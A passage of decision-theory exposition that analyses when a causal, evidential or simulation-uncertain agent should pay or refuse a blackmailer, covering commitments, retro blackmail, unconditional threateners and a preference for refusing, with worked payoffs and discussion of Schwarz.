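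For a demand of c and a threatened loss of h, the slope at p = 1 is h − 2c, so always paying is compatible only if the threatened loss is at least twice the demand. In retro blackmail the loss is only one and a half times the demand, which rules out always paying. Suppose the researcher makes the forecast by running the original code, and the agent can't tell whether it is in that run. An agent that expects to stay unmodified is then half confident that it is the simulation. Modifying itself saves the real agent $100 million if it is the simulation and costs $50 million if it isn't, so modifying itself is better. Retro blackmail therefore works against an ordinary causal agent but not this one, though the smaller demand in our first case can work against both.

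A threatener also weakens its position if it runs too many simulations. Suppose it runs n simulations and makes the demand only if the agent pays in all of them. A thirder that expects to pay then considers itself n times as likely to be simulated as real. Refusing saves 10 in a simulation and loses 90 in reality, so paying is no longer compatible when there are more than nine simulations.

All of this requires the agent to really doubt whether it is the simulation. In a comment on Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader quotes a similar argument, that the "you" who has received the threat might be a hypothetical version of yourself. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. An agent that is equally sure will pay. Generalised Generalised Thirding would still give such an agent some credence in being the prediction.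 If the probability that the threatener predicts payment equals the agent's probability of paying, the same three policies are compatible, so this theory also permits paying.

### Threateners who do not look first

In the cases so far, refusing helps only because it can prevent the demand. Some threateners may have bound themselves to make the demand and carry out the threat whatever they predict. Against such a threatener, an agent that pays loses 10 and an agent that refuses loses 100, however early it committed itself. Every theory considered here that aims to minimise the agent's losses therefore recommends paying if the agent knows it faces such a threatener. Simulating the agent makes no difference if the threatener ignores the result, and evidential and updateless agents gain nothing by refusing because the demand comes whether or not they would refuse.

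*Factors of extortion scenarios* explains why better prediction need not favour the victim. If two agents can read each other's source code, the threatener may give up because it foresees a refusal, or the victim may pay because it foresees that the threatener has committed itself. The paper finds no obvious solution. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may even have an advantage, because it can commit itself and rely on the other side to notice.

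The threatener also needs to be able to bind itself. In our case, punishing a refusal costs it 5 and gains it nothing once the agent has refused, so an unbound causal threatener that cares only about this encounter would not carry out its threat. An agent that knows this can safely ignore the threat. A threatener that can bind itself but can't tell its victims apart profits on average if more than a third of them pay. If victims can bind themselves to retaliate at a cost of 20 to the threatener, that threshold rises to 5/7. Each refusal lowers the proportion of victims who pay, but it can affect only commitments that threateners have not yet made.

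Suppose a proportion g of threateners make their demand no matter what, and the rest perfectly predict the agent's response before deciding whether to make one. An agent that bound itself to refuse early enough for the predictors' records to reflect it loses an average of 100g, and an agent that pays loses 10. Binding is worthwhile only if g is below 10%.

The simulation theory still permits refusing well above that level. If only the predicting threateners run simulations, refusing is compatible with CDT until g exceeds 10/19, or about 53%. An agent that expects to refuse when it is real has a reason to refuse in a simulation too, because paying there would lead to a real demand that it would then refuse. At a g of 40%, for example, this agent may keep refusing and lose 40 on average, whereas paying every time would lose 10.

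### A preference for refusing

None of the causal theorists discussed so far claims that refusing to pay has better consequences than paying once a threat has been received. Gauthier and Fisher come closest to claiming outright resistance, since Schwarz notes that cases like blackmail motivate both of their theories. But they defend refusing as the expression of a good disposition. Schwarz, who defends CDT, thinks it would be insane to refuse if you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar and were certain that nothing similar would ever happen again. The blackmailer might have left a different sort of person alone, but you can no longer choose to have been that sort of person.

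Schwarz suggests that a simpler way to make a causal agent resist is to change what it wants. Someone with enough pride may prefer to suffer the threatened loss rather than submit. In our case, the agent's dislike of submitting would have to be greater than 90. Refusing would then have the best consequences by its own standards, even after the demand had arrived. A threatener that knew about this preference would leave the agent alone, as it would an agent bound to refuse. He says that causal agents "with a vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail.

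Such a preference has the same effect as a commitment, and its timing matters in the same way. If the agent acquires it on Wednesday, a record from Tuesday won't show it. By the agent's earlier standards, acquiring it then leaves the agent 90 worse off if a demand comes, so a causal agent has no reason to do so. But if a designer writes the preference into the agent's original code, it also protects against retro blackmail, as long as the agent's dislike of submitting is equivalent to more than $50 million. The designer could get the same result by programming the agent to refuse. Either way, the agent will also refuse unconditional threateners and suffer the full loss, although the proud agent will prefer this to paying.

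The preference also has to apply to the right demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since both sides do better if they agree. The difference is that in extortion, the threatened outcome is worse for the victim than some default, such as what the other side would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. An agent that resented every demand backed by a possible loss would also turn down ordinary bargains and defy legitimate penalties.
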